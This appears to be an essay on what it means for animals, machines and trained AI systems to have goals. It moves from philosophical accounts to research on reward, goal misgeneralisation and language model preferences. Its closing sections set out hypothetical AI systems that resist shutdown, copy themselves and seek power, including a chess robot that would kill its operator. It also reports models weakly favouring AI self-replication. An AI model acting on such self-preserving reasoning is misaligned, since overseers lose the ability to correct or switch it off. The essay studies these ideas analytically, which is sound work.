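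He therefore added a condition about how the system is organised. In the bowl, a law of nature fixes how strongly gravity pulls the marble back from any given position. A steam engine, by contrast, can be regulated by a Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights on arms that swing outwards as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve. If someone unhitches the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. So the engine keeps a steady speed because of how its parts are connected, not just because of laws of nature. Bedau replies that the marble's return also depends on how the system is put together, since a push no longer produces an opposing pull if someone smashes the bowl.

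Other versions of Nagel's condition fail in similar ways. Requiring two independent forces that restore the end state would exclude the marble, but it would still count a steel pendulum with a magnet underneath as goal-directed, since gravity and magnetism both pull it back. Bedau concludes that it was a mistake to try to define goals without mentioning value.

Rosenblueth and colleagues exclude the marble in another way, by counting behaviour as purposeful only if it is *active*, meaning that the object supplies the energy for it. The marble only gives back the energy of the push. But they also classify a bird's soaring flight as passive, since the energy comes from outside, so their criterion also excludes the flight of a soaring vulture that may well be looking for food.

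A more promising difference is that the thermostat, the governor and the blood system each have a part that stands in for the quantity the system controls, and that part can be wrong. If someone holds a lamp next to the thermostat, the heating goes off and the room gets cold. If someone spins the governor with a separate motor, it will throttle an engine that is already too slow. In the blood system, a hormone carries the signal to the kidneys, and a patient who takes too much of a synthetic version retains water even when the blood is already too dilute. Nothing in the bowl stands in for the marble's position, so this kind of error can't occur there.

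The lamp also raises a doubt about *which* goal the thermostat has. The thermostat keeps its sensor at 20 degrees, which keeps the room at 20 degrees only if the two are at the same temperature. Wright's plankton similarly follow the light, not whatever makes dim water good for them. A person relying on a faulty thermometer would make the same mistake, but we would still say that she wanted a warm room, because she would change what she did once she felt the cold. The thermostat has no second source of information to correct its mistake, so the sensor's temperature is the better candidate for its goal, if it has one.

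### Mayr's programs

According to Okasha, the biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed if an evolved program inside the organism guides it to an endpoint at which it stops. Mayr was mainly thinking of instructions in DNA, although he allowed that learning could modify some programs. He thought feedback made such processes more precise but did not make them goal-directed. Because the program exists before the behaviour begins, explaining a salmon's journey by its destination does not require the future to cause the past.

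Nagel objected that being controlled by a program is not enough to make a process goal-directed. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, reports Nagel's counterexample of the knee-jerk reflex, which an inherited program controls but which doesn't persist towards any goal. Nagel also pointed out that we can't observe the program, so we must be judging goals by something else. Okasha answers that this confuses how we find out that a process has a goal with what makes it true that it has one. This reply is correct, and it applies to AI systems too, since most people who judge what goal a chess program has have never seen its code.

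The salmon also illustrates a problem for purely behavioural accounts. A salmon may still be trying to reach the stream where it hatched after that stream has dried up, even though it can receive no signal from the stream and will never arrive. Something in the fish has to specify the destination. Okasha doubts that this is a genetic program, because which genes are active depends heavily on the environment, and he prefers to appeal to an inner representation of the goal. Mayr's requirement that the program be *evolved* would exclude every machine, but Okasha's alternative need not, because a torpedo can also hold a representation of its target.

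Nagel had earlier wondered whether there is always an objective difference between systems that have goals and systems that don't. In a 1961 passage that Suppes quotes, he recalls that people before Newton thought heavy bodies fell and smoke rose in order to reach their natural places. Physics later made that way of talking unnecessary. Perhaps, then, whether a system counts as goal-directed depends partly on what else we know about it.

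### The intentional stance

Dennett built a theory of goals on a similar idea. When we take the *intentional stance* towards something, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever such an agent would do. For example, we can easily predict that a chess program will take an undefended queen if we assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, whereas predicting its move from the voltages in its chips is hopeless in practice. For Dennett, a system has goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour by taking the intentional stance, whatever it is made of and wherever it came from.

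The stance is useful only when it explains or predicts behaviour better than the alternatives do. This answers the common objection that it makes goals too easy to attribute, since we could predict that a book will stay on its shelf by saying that it wants to stay there, or that a stone will land by saying that it wants to reach the ground. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that a desire to reach the ground doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. Similarly, anyone who knows that books don't move by themselves gains nothing from adding that the book wants to stay there. The thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

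In another version of the objection, a being that could calculate the path of every particle in a mouse could predict where the mouse will go without mentioning cheese. If having a goal depends on whether attributing it is useful, the mouse seems to have a goal for us but not for this being. A defender of Dennett can reply that the calculation would leave out the fact that the mouse would also have reached the cheese if someone had blocked its path and left another one open. I think this reply works, because what the mouse would do does not depend on who is watching. But it supports only the claim that the mouse has some goal, since many different goals may predict the same movements.

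### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer compares two kinds of hypothesis about a moving object. A *device* hypothesis is a rule that links what the object senses to what it does. An *agent* hypothesis gives the object a goal and assumes that it usually takes the best available step towards it, with occasional random mistakes. The observer begins by considering the two kinds equally likely. If *A* is the average probability that the agent hypotheses gave to the observed path, and *D* is the average for the device hypotheses, then by Bayes' rule

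P(agent) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

The test used a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the natural logarithm of *A* was −11.31 and that of *D* was −18.16. The difference is 6.85, so the odds in favour of an agent were e⁶·⁸⁵, or about 940 to 1. When the triangle ran in circles or turned at every wall it met, the device hypotheses did far better. In another run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, but the odds still favoured an agent because an aimless object would have been very unlikely to reach the balloon.

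The result depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. A triangle that set off towards one balloon and then turned to another looked like a device until the calculation allowed agents to change their goals. The observer also considered only four goals, one for each balloon. If "stay close to the walls" had been a fifth, the wall-follower might have looked more like an agent. The assumption that mistakes are random is also doubtful. A weak chess player is trying to win, but she loses because she repeatedly overlooks the same kinds of threat.

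### A mouse with two choices

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how *strongly* a system's behaviour points to a given goal. They express the goal as a utility function and measure how much better we can predict the behaviour by assuming that the system pursues it. A competent agent and a clumsy one will behave differently, so they consider every level of success that an agent could achieve. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, in order to assume as little as possible about the agent. They then pick the level that best predicts what the system actually does, and compare its predictions with those of someone who treats every action as equally likely. They call the result *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.)

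In their simplest example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese to its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. The utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. A mouse that does so with probability *q* has an expected utility of 2*q* − 1, so each level of success corresponds to one value of *q*. The measure is then the largest value, over all *q*, of

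0.8 ln *q* + 0.2 ln(1 − *q*) − ln(1/2).

The best prediction is the true one, *q* = 0.8. The first two terms then sum to −0.50, and −ln(1/2) is 0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 + 0.69 = 0.69, the highest score possible with two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0.

A mouse that always turns left is perfectly predictable, but it gets the cheese only half the time. Assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help us predict it, so it also scores 0. The measure therefore does more than detect regular behaviour. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, because the measure doesn't distinguish maximising the utility from minimising it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could add a minus sign for such cases.

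The scores also add up across choices. If the first mouse makes ten separate choices of this kind, its total is about 1.9. Assuming that the mouse is after cheese, with the right level of competence, would then typically make its record about seven times as probable as assuming that it moves at random. A low score may therefore mean only that we have seen too few choices or measured the wrong outcome.

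### When a means looks like an end

The same mouse shows why such measures have trouble identifying a *fundamental* goal. Suppose eating the cheese raises its chance of having pups from 20% to 30%, and let the utility now be 1 if it has pups and 0 if it doesn't. A mouse that goes to the cheese with probability *q* has an expected utility of 0.2 + 0.1*q*. Each level of success again corresponds to one value of *q*, so the rest of the calculation is unchanged, and the mouse scores 0.19 for pups, just as it did for cheese. We can't tell from this evidence whether it wants cheese for its own sake, wants cheese as a means to pups, or wants both.

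MacDermott and colleagues prove a more general result. If a system's choices affect an end only through some means, the system will appear at least as goal-directed towards the means as towards the end, provided that we consider every possible utility function for each. They call such means *pseudo-terminal goals*. The result is useful for detecting goals, because a system's aim for next week will be detectable in its behaviour tomorrow. But it also implies that a high goal-directedness score for an outcome is no evidence that the outcome is a fundamental goal rather than a means to one.

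One of their experiments shows that even the best-fitting goal can be the wrong one. They calculated the best way to move through a small grid when the goal was to reach any square in a certain region. As they enlarged the region in stages, the score for this goal fell, because more ways of moving would have succeeded. But when they searched many possible utility functions, they found one that still fitted well, and it rewarded only the nearest squares of the region. An observer would have concluded that the system wanted those squares in particular, when it had taken the shortest way to a goal that included others.

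Different goals can also fit everything a system has done so far but imply different behaviour in new situations. If there has never been a fire, a thermostat's record fits "keep the room at 20 degrees" and "keep the room at 20 degrees unless the house is on fire" equally well. The problem becomes much worse if we allow utility functions that refer to the system's own actions, because any system that behaves in a fixed way is perfectly pursuing the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that it would not be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. They propose considering only outcomes outside the system's actions, such as where the mouse ends up. This rules out the trivial goal, but we still have to choose between cheese and pups as the mouse's goal.

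### Blocking the means and removing the end

An experimenter can intervene as well as watch. Suppose we want to know whether the flight agent visits an airline's website only as a means to booking a flight. We can block the means by taking the website offline. If the agent tries another site that sells the same flight, the first site was replaceable, as we would expect of a means. We can also remove the end by telling the agent that the traveller already has a ticket. If it stops looking at fares, it was probably looking at them in order to book. Dickinson's tests on rats use much the same reasoning.

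A negative result is harder to interpret. If the agent keeps looking at fares, it may value finding fares for its own sake, have a fixed routine, or not have taken in the message about the ticket. For the mouse, we could add a contraceptive to the cheese and put untreated grain in the opposite corner. A mouse that still prefers the cheese either isn't pursuing pups or doesn't know what the cheese does. To separate these explanations, we would have to give the mouse a chance to learn the difference, then check that it could use what it had learned for some other purpose.

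MacDermott and colleagues suggest that tests of this kind might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, because a true goal should still predict what a system does after its circumstances change. Their own measure doesn't test for this. It depends on the situations the system happens to meet, so two nearly identical systems can get very different scores if one early choice leads them to different places.

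Each experiment also tests only one link in the chain. When the agent stops looking at fares, we learn that fares were a means to the booking, but the booking may itself be a means to something we haven't thought of removing. No finite series of experiments on behaviour can rule this out, but looking inside the system might. If nothing in the agent represents any outcome beyond the booking, the agent can't want the booking for some further purpose, even if the traveller does.

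### Two brains that behave alike

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, gives a clear example of what we can miss by looking only at behaviour. Simulated creatures moved left or right as blocks fell towards them one at a time, and had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Each creature's brain had at most eight on-off elements (two sensors, two motors and four in between). The experimenters started 50 separate populations with unconnected brains and selected for success at the task. After 60,000 generations, 13 of the populations had produced creatures that never made a mistake.

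The 13 perfect creatures had two kinds of brain. In seven of them, signals ran only from the sensors towards the motors. The other six had loops, so that some elements influenced each other. "It tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" describes both kinds of creature equally well, because they were all selected for doing that.

Albantakis argues that only a brain with such loops could have a goal that means anything to the creature itself. She relies on integrated information theory, a contested theory of consciousness. It holds that a set of parts forms a single entity only if every part both affects and depends on the rest. By this standard, two of the inner elements in one of the looped brains form a tiny entity with its own boundary. A one-way brain is only "a cascade of switches", and any boundary around part of it is drawn by an observer. She therefore thinks that to find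 out whether a system has goals of its own, we need to examine how its parts affect one another rather than how it behaves.

If she is right, no experiment on behaviour alone could settle the question, because she accepts that a large enough one-way network could in principle perform any task. But her standard is at best a necessary condition. Two on-off elements that influence each other meet it, and she says herself that the creatures are far from having intrinsic goals. The standard also doesn't show which goal an integrated system has. The practical case for integration is stronger, since a harder version of the task led to more integrated brains, which can do more with the same number of elements.

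Her discussion of information is more useful for identifying goals, and it does not require the theory. In a similar task, creatures with larger brains carried only about 0.6 bits of information about their surroundings beyond what their sensors were registering at the time. (One bit answers a yes-or-no question if both answers are equally likely.) So a creature can be good at catching the right blocks while storing very little about them. Albantakis also warns that even if an experimenter can read a block's size from the state of a creature's brain, the creature may not be using that information. To find out, the experimenter would have to change the state and see whether the behaviour changed.

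We can ask the same about winning. Orseau and colleagues mention that one of the neural networks in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays at a high level without looking ahead. It simply receives a position and produces a move. "It wants to win at Go" is a far simpler description than a list of its numerical settings, so the intentional stance works very well on it. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, we could redirect a program that searches ahead just by changing the final score, as with the chess program. The network on its own has no such score, so it would keep making the moves that used to win until someone retrained it.

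## What training puts into a learned system

Engineers chose the Go network's layout and training method, and an algorithm adjusted its numerical settings until it played well. Nobody wrote down its moves, and it has no ancestors that reproduced, so if it has goals, they come neither from a programmer who specified them nor from natural selection. But like natural selection, training keeps what works, so we can try to rebuild the Darwinian argument with training in place of evolution.

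### Training and evolution, term by term

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, compares the two processes in general terms. In both, something acts on an environment, and feedback from the environment determines which of its features last. For neural networks, whose adjustable values engineers call *weights*, the comparison looks like this:

| | Natural selection | Training |
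|---|---|---|
| What changes | a population | one network |
| What stores the changes | genomes | weights |
| Source of changes | mutation and recombination | calculated adjustments |
| Which changes last | those that raise fitness | those that lower loss or raise reward |
| Who sets the standard | nobody | developers |

Mutations occur regardless of whether they help, like random turns of Fisher's focusing knob. A training algorithm calculates which way to move each weight to improve performance. In a network with a million weights, a small random step is as likely to worsen performance as to improve it. Even when it helps, it typically achieves only about a thousandth as much as the best step of the same length (the ratio is about one over the square root of the number of weights). Reinforcement learning estimates the best direction by trial and error, so its steps are less accurate but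 still far from random.

A rat with bad genes may leave no pups, whereas a network that does badly stays in training with slightly different weights. The network can therefore keep its useful features without having to avoid death or copy itself. Fitness also depends on everything that affects how many descendants an animal leaves, while reward depends only on what the developers' rule measures. Selection on rats never stops, but training usually stops before people use the network.

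Weights are only loosely like genomes. A genome helps to build a brain, which then learns for the rest of the animal's life. Weights produce the network's behaviour directly, so in that respect they are more like the connections between nerve cells. We could therefore compare training with an animal's learning instead of its evolution. Either way, we have to ask whether a system aims at the signal that shaped it.

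### Reward in place of reproduction

With these substitutions, the Darwinian argument becomes:

1. A trained network is the product of many small adjustments.
2. Training favours adjustments that bring more reward.
3. So the network's dispositions come to be organised around getting reward.
4. What all of a system's dispositions are organised around is its fundamental goal.

The network's fundamental goal is therefore reward, not reproduction. The fact that evolved systems want to survive or multiply doesn't mean trained systems must, because training optimizes for reward.

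Many researchers talk as if this conclusion were true. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes a standard textbook that describes reinforcement learning agents as constantly trying to get more reward. It also discusses the *reward hypothesis*, that we can think of any goal as maximising total reward. Bowling and colleagues showed that this works only for preferences that meet five conditions. One, completeness, requires a ranking of every pair of outcomes, so it excludes someone who thinks that happiness and justice can't be compared. But the hypothesis is about whether a designer can express a goal as a reward. Even if a designer could do this for every goal, a system trained on the reward might not acquire the goal.

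The argument oddly implies that a language model trained only to predict text would have low loss as its fundamental goal. A system with that goal would have a reason to steer a conversation towards text that is easy to predict, such as one word repeated forever. But training doesn't encourage this, because the model's predictions during training never affect which text comes next. Butlin thinks that whether a system's outputs affect its later inputs during training determines whether it has goals at all.

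### Why Butlin thinks reinforcement learning gives rise to goals

Butlin starts from Dretske's theory of action. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets comes to peck when its visual system is in a certain state, partly because that state occurs when red pellets are in view. For Dretske, the state now represents red pellets, and pecking is an action. A thermostat doesn't act in this sense, because its makers built in its response to temperature and it learned nothing.

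Butlin objects that Dretske's theory is too broad. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to assign photographs to 1,000 categories. Pictures of pandas cause a pattern of activity in the network that leads it to answer "panda", and it learned to respond this way because the pattern correlates with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, although it doesn't seem to pursue anything. It learned by *supervised learning*, in which the training program supplies the correct answer after each guess, and the guess has no effect on which picture comes next.

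DQN, which learned to play Atari games at a human level, used reinforcement learning. Nobody told it the correct move. It received only the change in score, and its moves affected what appeared on the screen next. To do well, it had to learn which moves led to good positions as well as which ones scored immediately. It did this by estimating *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each move, it adjusted the estimate in the direction of

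*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the immediate reward, γ discounts later rewards, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next state.

Suppose a room contains a gem and a key. Taking the gem scores 2 points and ends the game. Taking the key scores nothing, but the key opens a chest worth 10. γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and the program corrects each error in full. The first time the program opens the chest, its estimate for doing so rises to 10. The next time it takes the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for taking the key rises to 9. From then on the program prefers the key to the gem, even though the key itself scores nothing.

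Butlin concludes that a system is an agent and has goals only if it learned to produce its outputs through a process sensitive to their consequences. A language model trained only to predict text does not meet this condition. The flight agent may meet it if its developers rewarded it for completing whole tasks. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) adds that systems that use a model of their environment to look ahead may even act for reasons.

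Engineers could use supervised learning to train a second network to copy all of DQN's moves. Butlin denies that the copy would be an agent, because its training wasn't sensitive to consequences. But if the copy happened to end up with exactly the same weights as DQN, his test would have the same problem as the claim that only one of two identical robots owns its goal.

The distinction is more useful as evidence of what a network is likely to contain. Reinforcement learning pushes a network to keep track of consequences, unlike training it to label photographs. Training it to predict text may do so indirectly, since a good way to predict the next move in a chess game is to work out what a player who wants to win would do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites a model that learned only to predict moves in the board game Othello,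 but formed an internal representation of the board that affected its predictions. This shows that learning to predict can produce more than a list of likely continuations, although a representation of the board is not a goal.

Even if DQN has a goal, Butlin's argument doesn't establish that it aims at reward. He explains DQN's moves by their past contribution to reward and treats that contribution as a standard by which the whole system can succeed or fail. He also says he isn't trying to describe how goal-directed behaviour in animals differs from habit. He is therefore describing something closer to a function of the whole system than to an outcome the system aims at.

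### Turner's rubbish-collecting robot

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes a system but does not normally become its main aim. To make the claim testable, he asks what the system would choose if it could get the reward without doing the task, or do the task without getting the reward.

Suppose someone trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin, pressing a reward button whenever it succeeds. Each press strengthens the computations that led to success, such as those for recognising rubbish and closing the gripper. Later, the robot learns what the button does and that it could press the button itself. Turner sees no reason to expect that it will, because training strengthened the computations about rubbish that produced its past successes. One might object that the robot could have started out computing that binning rubbish leads to reward. Turner replies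 that if the room has a blue wall, we could equally suppose that the robot started out computing that binning rubbish leads to seeing a blue wall.

He also rejects the inference that a system aims at whatever it was selected for. If a robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches a red object, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for getting reward. Evolution selected for inclusive fitness without producing animals that pursue it. This is a good objection to premise 4, but a counterexample refutes only the general rule and does not show that reward-seeking is unlikely in any particular trained system.

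Turner later limited his claim to methods that adjust a network's behaviour directly, without using a model to look ahead. A comment on *many arguments for ai x risk are wrong* points out that programs like AlphaGo also search for the moves with the highest reward. These programs aim at reward in a sense, but that reward is just the value of winning a game of Go. They can't consider tampering with the score, because they compare only moves on the board.

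Language models are a harder case, and Turner says he has not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a model that has already learned to predict text. Such a model contains a lot of information about tests, marks and examiners. Computations about what will get a high mark could therefore be present from the start, and training would strengthen them whenever they worked. So reward could become a trained system's goal, but showing that it had would take evidence from the system itself, not just the fact that it was trained with rewards.

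### Learned objectives and the misplaced coin

A trained system may instead aim at something that accompanied reward in training. Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave an influential account of this in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training searches for weights that do well on a *base objective*, such as reward. Sometimes the resulting network also searches, comparing possible plans by its own standard, which they call the *mesa-objective*. Nobody writes this standard, and it only has to lead to good results on the training tasks.

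The two objectives might differ because a substitute is easier to use. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who stubs a toe and has to calculate the effect on their inclusive fitness before deciding whether to avoid doing it again, which would take much longer than simply disliking pain. They also stress that a system can achieve a result without searching for ways to achieve it, as a bottle cap does when it keeps water in a bottle. A network that does well in training may therefore have no mesa-objective.

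Researchers have since produced simple examples of systems that learned the wrong objective. CoinRun is a platform game in which a character must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. OpenAI made it in 2018 to test whether agents could cope with levels they had not met in training. The coin was always at the far right of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on this game and then moved the coin. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Agents trained with the coin moved in just 2% of levels missed it much less often.

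Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agents' skills carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not. The experiment shows that a system trained to collect coins need not be pursuing coins. It is weaker evidence that the agents weren't pursuing reward, because an agent that wanted reward and wrongly expected it at the end of the level would also have run past the coin. The agents may also have had no goal, only a habit of running right and jumping over obstacles.

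Another of their games shows how a means can start to look like an end. Agents earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting another one always helped. In test levels with more keys than chests, the agents went on collecting keys they could not use. As the example of the gem and the key suggests, this may be because reinforcement learning passes the chest's value back to the act of taking the key. If collecting keys was a goal of these agents, it was fundamental on the weakest reading of the term, even though they acquired it only because keys opened chests.

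### Whether language models have stable preferences

Researchers have looked for goals in language models by asking them to choose between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from a list of 500 outcomes, which included receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. They presented each pair in both orders and repeated each question ten times. They then assumed that the utility of an outcome *x* varies randomly around a mean μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*), so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

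Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or 84%.

The larger the model, the better such utilities fitted its choices. A model has a preference cycle if, for example, it prefers a kayak to a horse, the horse to a parrot and the parrot to the kayak. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of sets of three options, but the largest models had cycles in less than 1%. When these models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

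*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model has to answer with a single token, its rule for picking the token is mathematically identical to a standard economic model of choice. We can therefore always find utilities that fit a model's choices from one menu, so we learn little from a good fit there. A better test is whether the same utilities predict its choices from other menus. The paper found a high degree of consistency on this test too, but it measured what models choose before they reason, and it leaves open whether the preferences survive reasoning.

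Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models favour their own reproduction. They wrote outcomes in which AI systems with varying degrees of similarity to the model copy themselves, and scored each outcome by multiplying relatedness by reproductive benefit, as on the left-hand side of Hamilton's rule. The models' utilities were moderately correlated with these scores, and in some models the correlation was above 0.5. But a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in utility, far less than we would expect if every other preference served reproduction. The models might also have learned this preference from human writing about AI.

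Preferences that depended on the exact wording of the questions would be poor candidates for goals. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues got similar rankings from two OpenAI models after translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors and relabelling the options. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave three leading models medical dilemmas and reworded the values at stake. The models changed their decisions less than 9% of the time, which was not clearly more than the 3% when they got the same question again. They changed their decisions far more often when the researchers reversed the ethical content.

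Other preferences are less stable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) examined how models rank countries on various traits. Rewording the prompt significantly shifted the results, in the statistical sense, for 34% of the 90 combinations of country and trait, while changing the *deployment context*, the setting in which someone is using the model, did so for 76%. Mazeika and colleagues found little change when they put their questions after long passages of computer code, so not every change of context matters. But a goal that governed everything a model did should not vary much with deployment context.

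Stable preferences may also fail to affect what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes earlier research in which models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. Similarly, a person who says they would rather cure a disease than own a kayak may not be trying to cure anything.

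### How hard models pursue a goal in a prompt

A more direct approach is to give a model a goal and measure how much effort it makes. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate lack of effort from lack of ability. They first tested models on the parts of a task, then calculated how well each model would do on the whole task if it made full use of its abilities. They defined goal-directedness as

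(actual result − random result) / (best result with these abilities − random result).

One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a ruler that gives slightly different readings each time. If random towers average 15 cm and a model's abilities would allow 18 cm, a model that reaches 17 cm has made 2 cm of a possible 3 cm gain, so its score is 2/3. Most of the eight models scored below 1. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but started building without doing so. Telling another model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still did less than its abilities allowed.

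These models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better. Everitt and colleagues tested the models only on the goal in the prompt. They suggest that training may have given the models other aims, such as keeping answers short, which could conflict with careful measurement, so a low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports signs of such interference in a language model that moved through small mazes towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that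 this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

They also trained a separate program to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. This suggests the model was often heading for the goal with an inaccurate map. But Albantakis's warning about reading a creature's brain applies here too. Small changes to the relevant activity did not reliably change the model's moves, so it isn't clear that the model was using the information the researchers had found.

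### Prompts, characters and preferences as fundamental goals

When a traveller asks for a ticket, booking it could be a fundamental goal for the flight agent on the weakest reading, or it could be a means to helping the traveller. If we told the agent that the wedding is off and it stopped to ask what to do, booking was probably not an end in itself. The steps of the task serve the booking, but the useless key suggests that a goal in a prompt may not govern everything an agent does. The booking is also a poor fit for the reading that requires the goal to be the agent's own, because the traveller can replace it with a single sentence, much as a new owner gives the vending machine a new job.

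Developers also train models to behave as a consistent character, for example one that is helpful, honest and harmless. If the model is honest even when honesty doesn't help anyone, honesty may be fundamental on the weakest reading. But honesty can conflict with helpfulness, so the character need not have a single goal that all its others serve. The character is more plausibly the system's own than a goal in a prompt is, because it persists from one conversation to the next, and developers who changed their minds would have to retrain the model or override the character with instructions.

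However, instructions can sometimes replace the character entirely. Mazeika and colleagues told a model that it was a particular politician and measured its preferences again. The utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, but those it gave as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13, even though the weights were the same for all three. An actor keeps her own values while playing a villain, and we have evidence of those values from when she is not performing. With a model, even the answers it gives in its usual character might come from one more role.

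A stable preference could be for an end or for a means. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with 20 scenarios in which one situation is more likely than another to lead to a good outcome. Larger models tended to value the situations according to the outcomes they led to, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. So the models seem to prefer some things as means, which suggests that they prefer others as ends. But a ranking of outcomes shows at most what would count as success, and a preference is a goal only if it also directs what the model does.

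Fitting one utility function to all of a model's choices also doesn't show that they serve a single goal, because one number can summarise several unrelated aims, as in the sliding-block puzzle.

A preference can be a model's own even if developers can easily rewrite it, just as a child's wants can be the child's own even if parents shaped them. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73% to 91%. But a preference that is easy to change doesn't necessarily depend on someone else's current wishes. The shifts between roles and settings are better evidence that a model's preferences aren't its own, because they occur without retraining.

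## Survival, copying and unchanged goals as means to a designed end

A designed system may have a reason to keep running even if the goal it got from its maker or from training has nothing to do with survival, because a machine that is off can't do much to achieve its goal. Quillette quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." A coffee robot that reasoned this way would not need a survival instinct or ancestors that had survived.

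### A chess robot that resists being unplugged

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that a sufficiently powerful robot whose only goal is to play good chess will, unless its makers design it very carefully, break into other computers to copy itself, take whatever resources it can, and try to stop anyone who wants to unplug it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains why it would resist being unplugged. A future in which the robot is unplugged contains no more chess, so the robot gives that future a very low utility. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill him, since nothing in its utility function counts against murder.

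Suppose the robot wins ten games a day and would otherwise run for another year. If it lets someone unplug it, it will miss 3,650 wins, whereas if it spends a whole day preventing this, it will miss only ten.

Copying helps too, because a copy could go on winning if someone unplugged the original. In Tierra, programs that copied themselves spread whether or not copying was good for anything else. The chess robot, by contrast, would copy itself only to get more wins, and only if the copy also had the goal of winning at chess. Even then, the copy's wins might not count if the original's goal was to win games itself, rather than for games to be won.

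Bostrom calls the general claim the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The thesis implies that we can predict some of a machine's intermediate goals without knowing its final goal, even if almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence.

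### What Turner and colleagues proved

Zador and LeCun argued that people expect machines to seek dominance because they wrongly credit them with the instincts of evolved animals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) derive a similar expectation mathematically, without appealing to instincts. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and ask which behaviour would be *optimal*, meaning that no other would earn more. They represent being switched off as a state the agent can never leave.

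Suppose that a robot can either let someone switch it off or settle permanently in one of three rooms. It cares only about its long-run average reward, so all that matters is where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the three rooms and the off state, and the off state gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. In the other 18, the optimal robot avoids being switched off. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, it would avoid being switched off in 99% of cases. It does so because one of the rooms is usually better than being off, not because it values survival.

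Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. However rewards are assigned to states, at least as many rearrangements of them favour ending up in another state as favour ending up in the off state. They also define an agent's *power* as its ability to achieve a range of goals. Staying on usually keeps more options open, which increases this power. For example, if rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2, while an agent that can choose between two states can expect 2/3.

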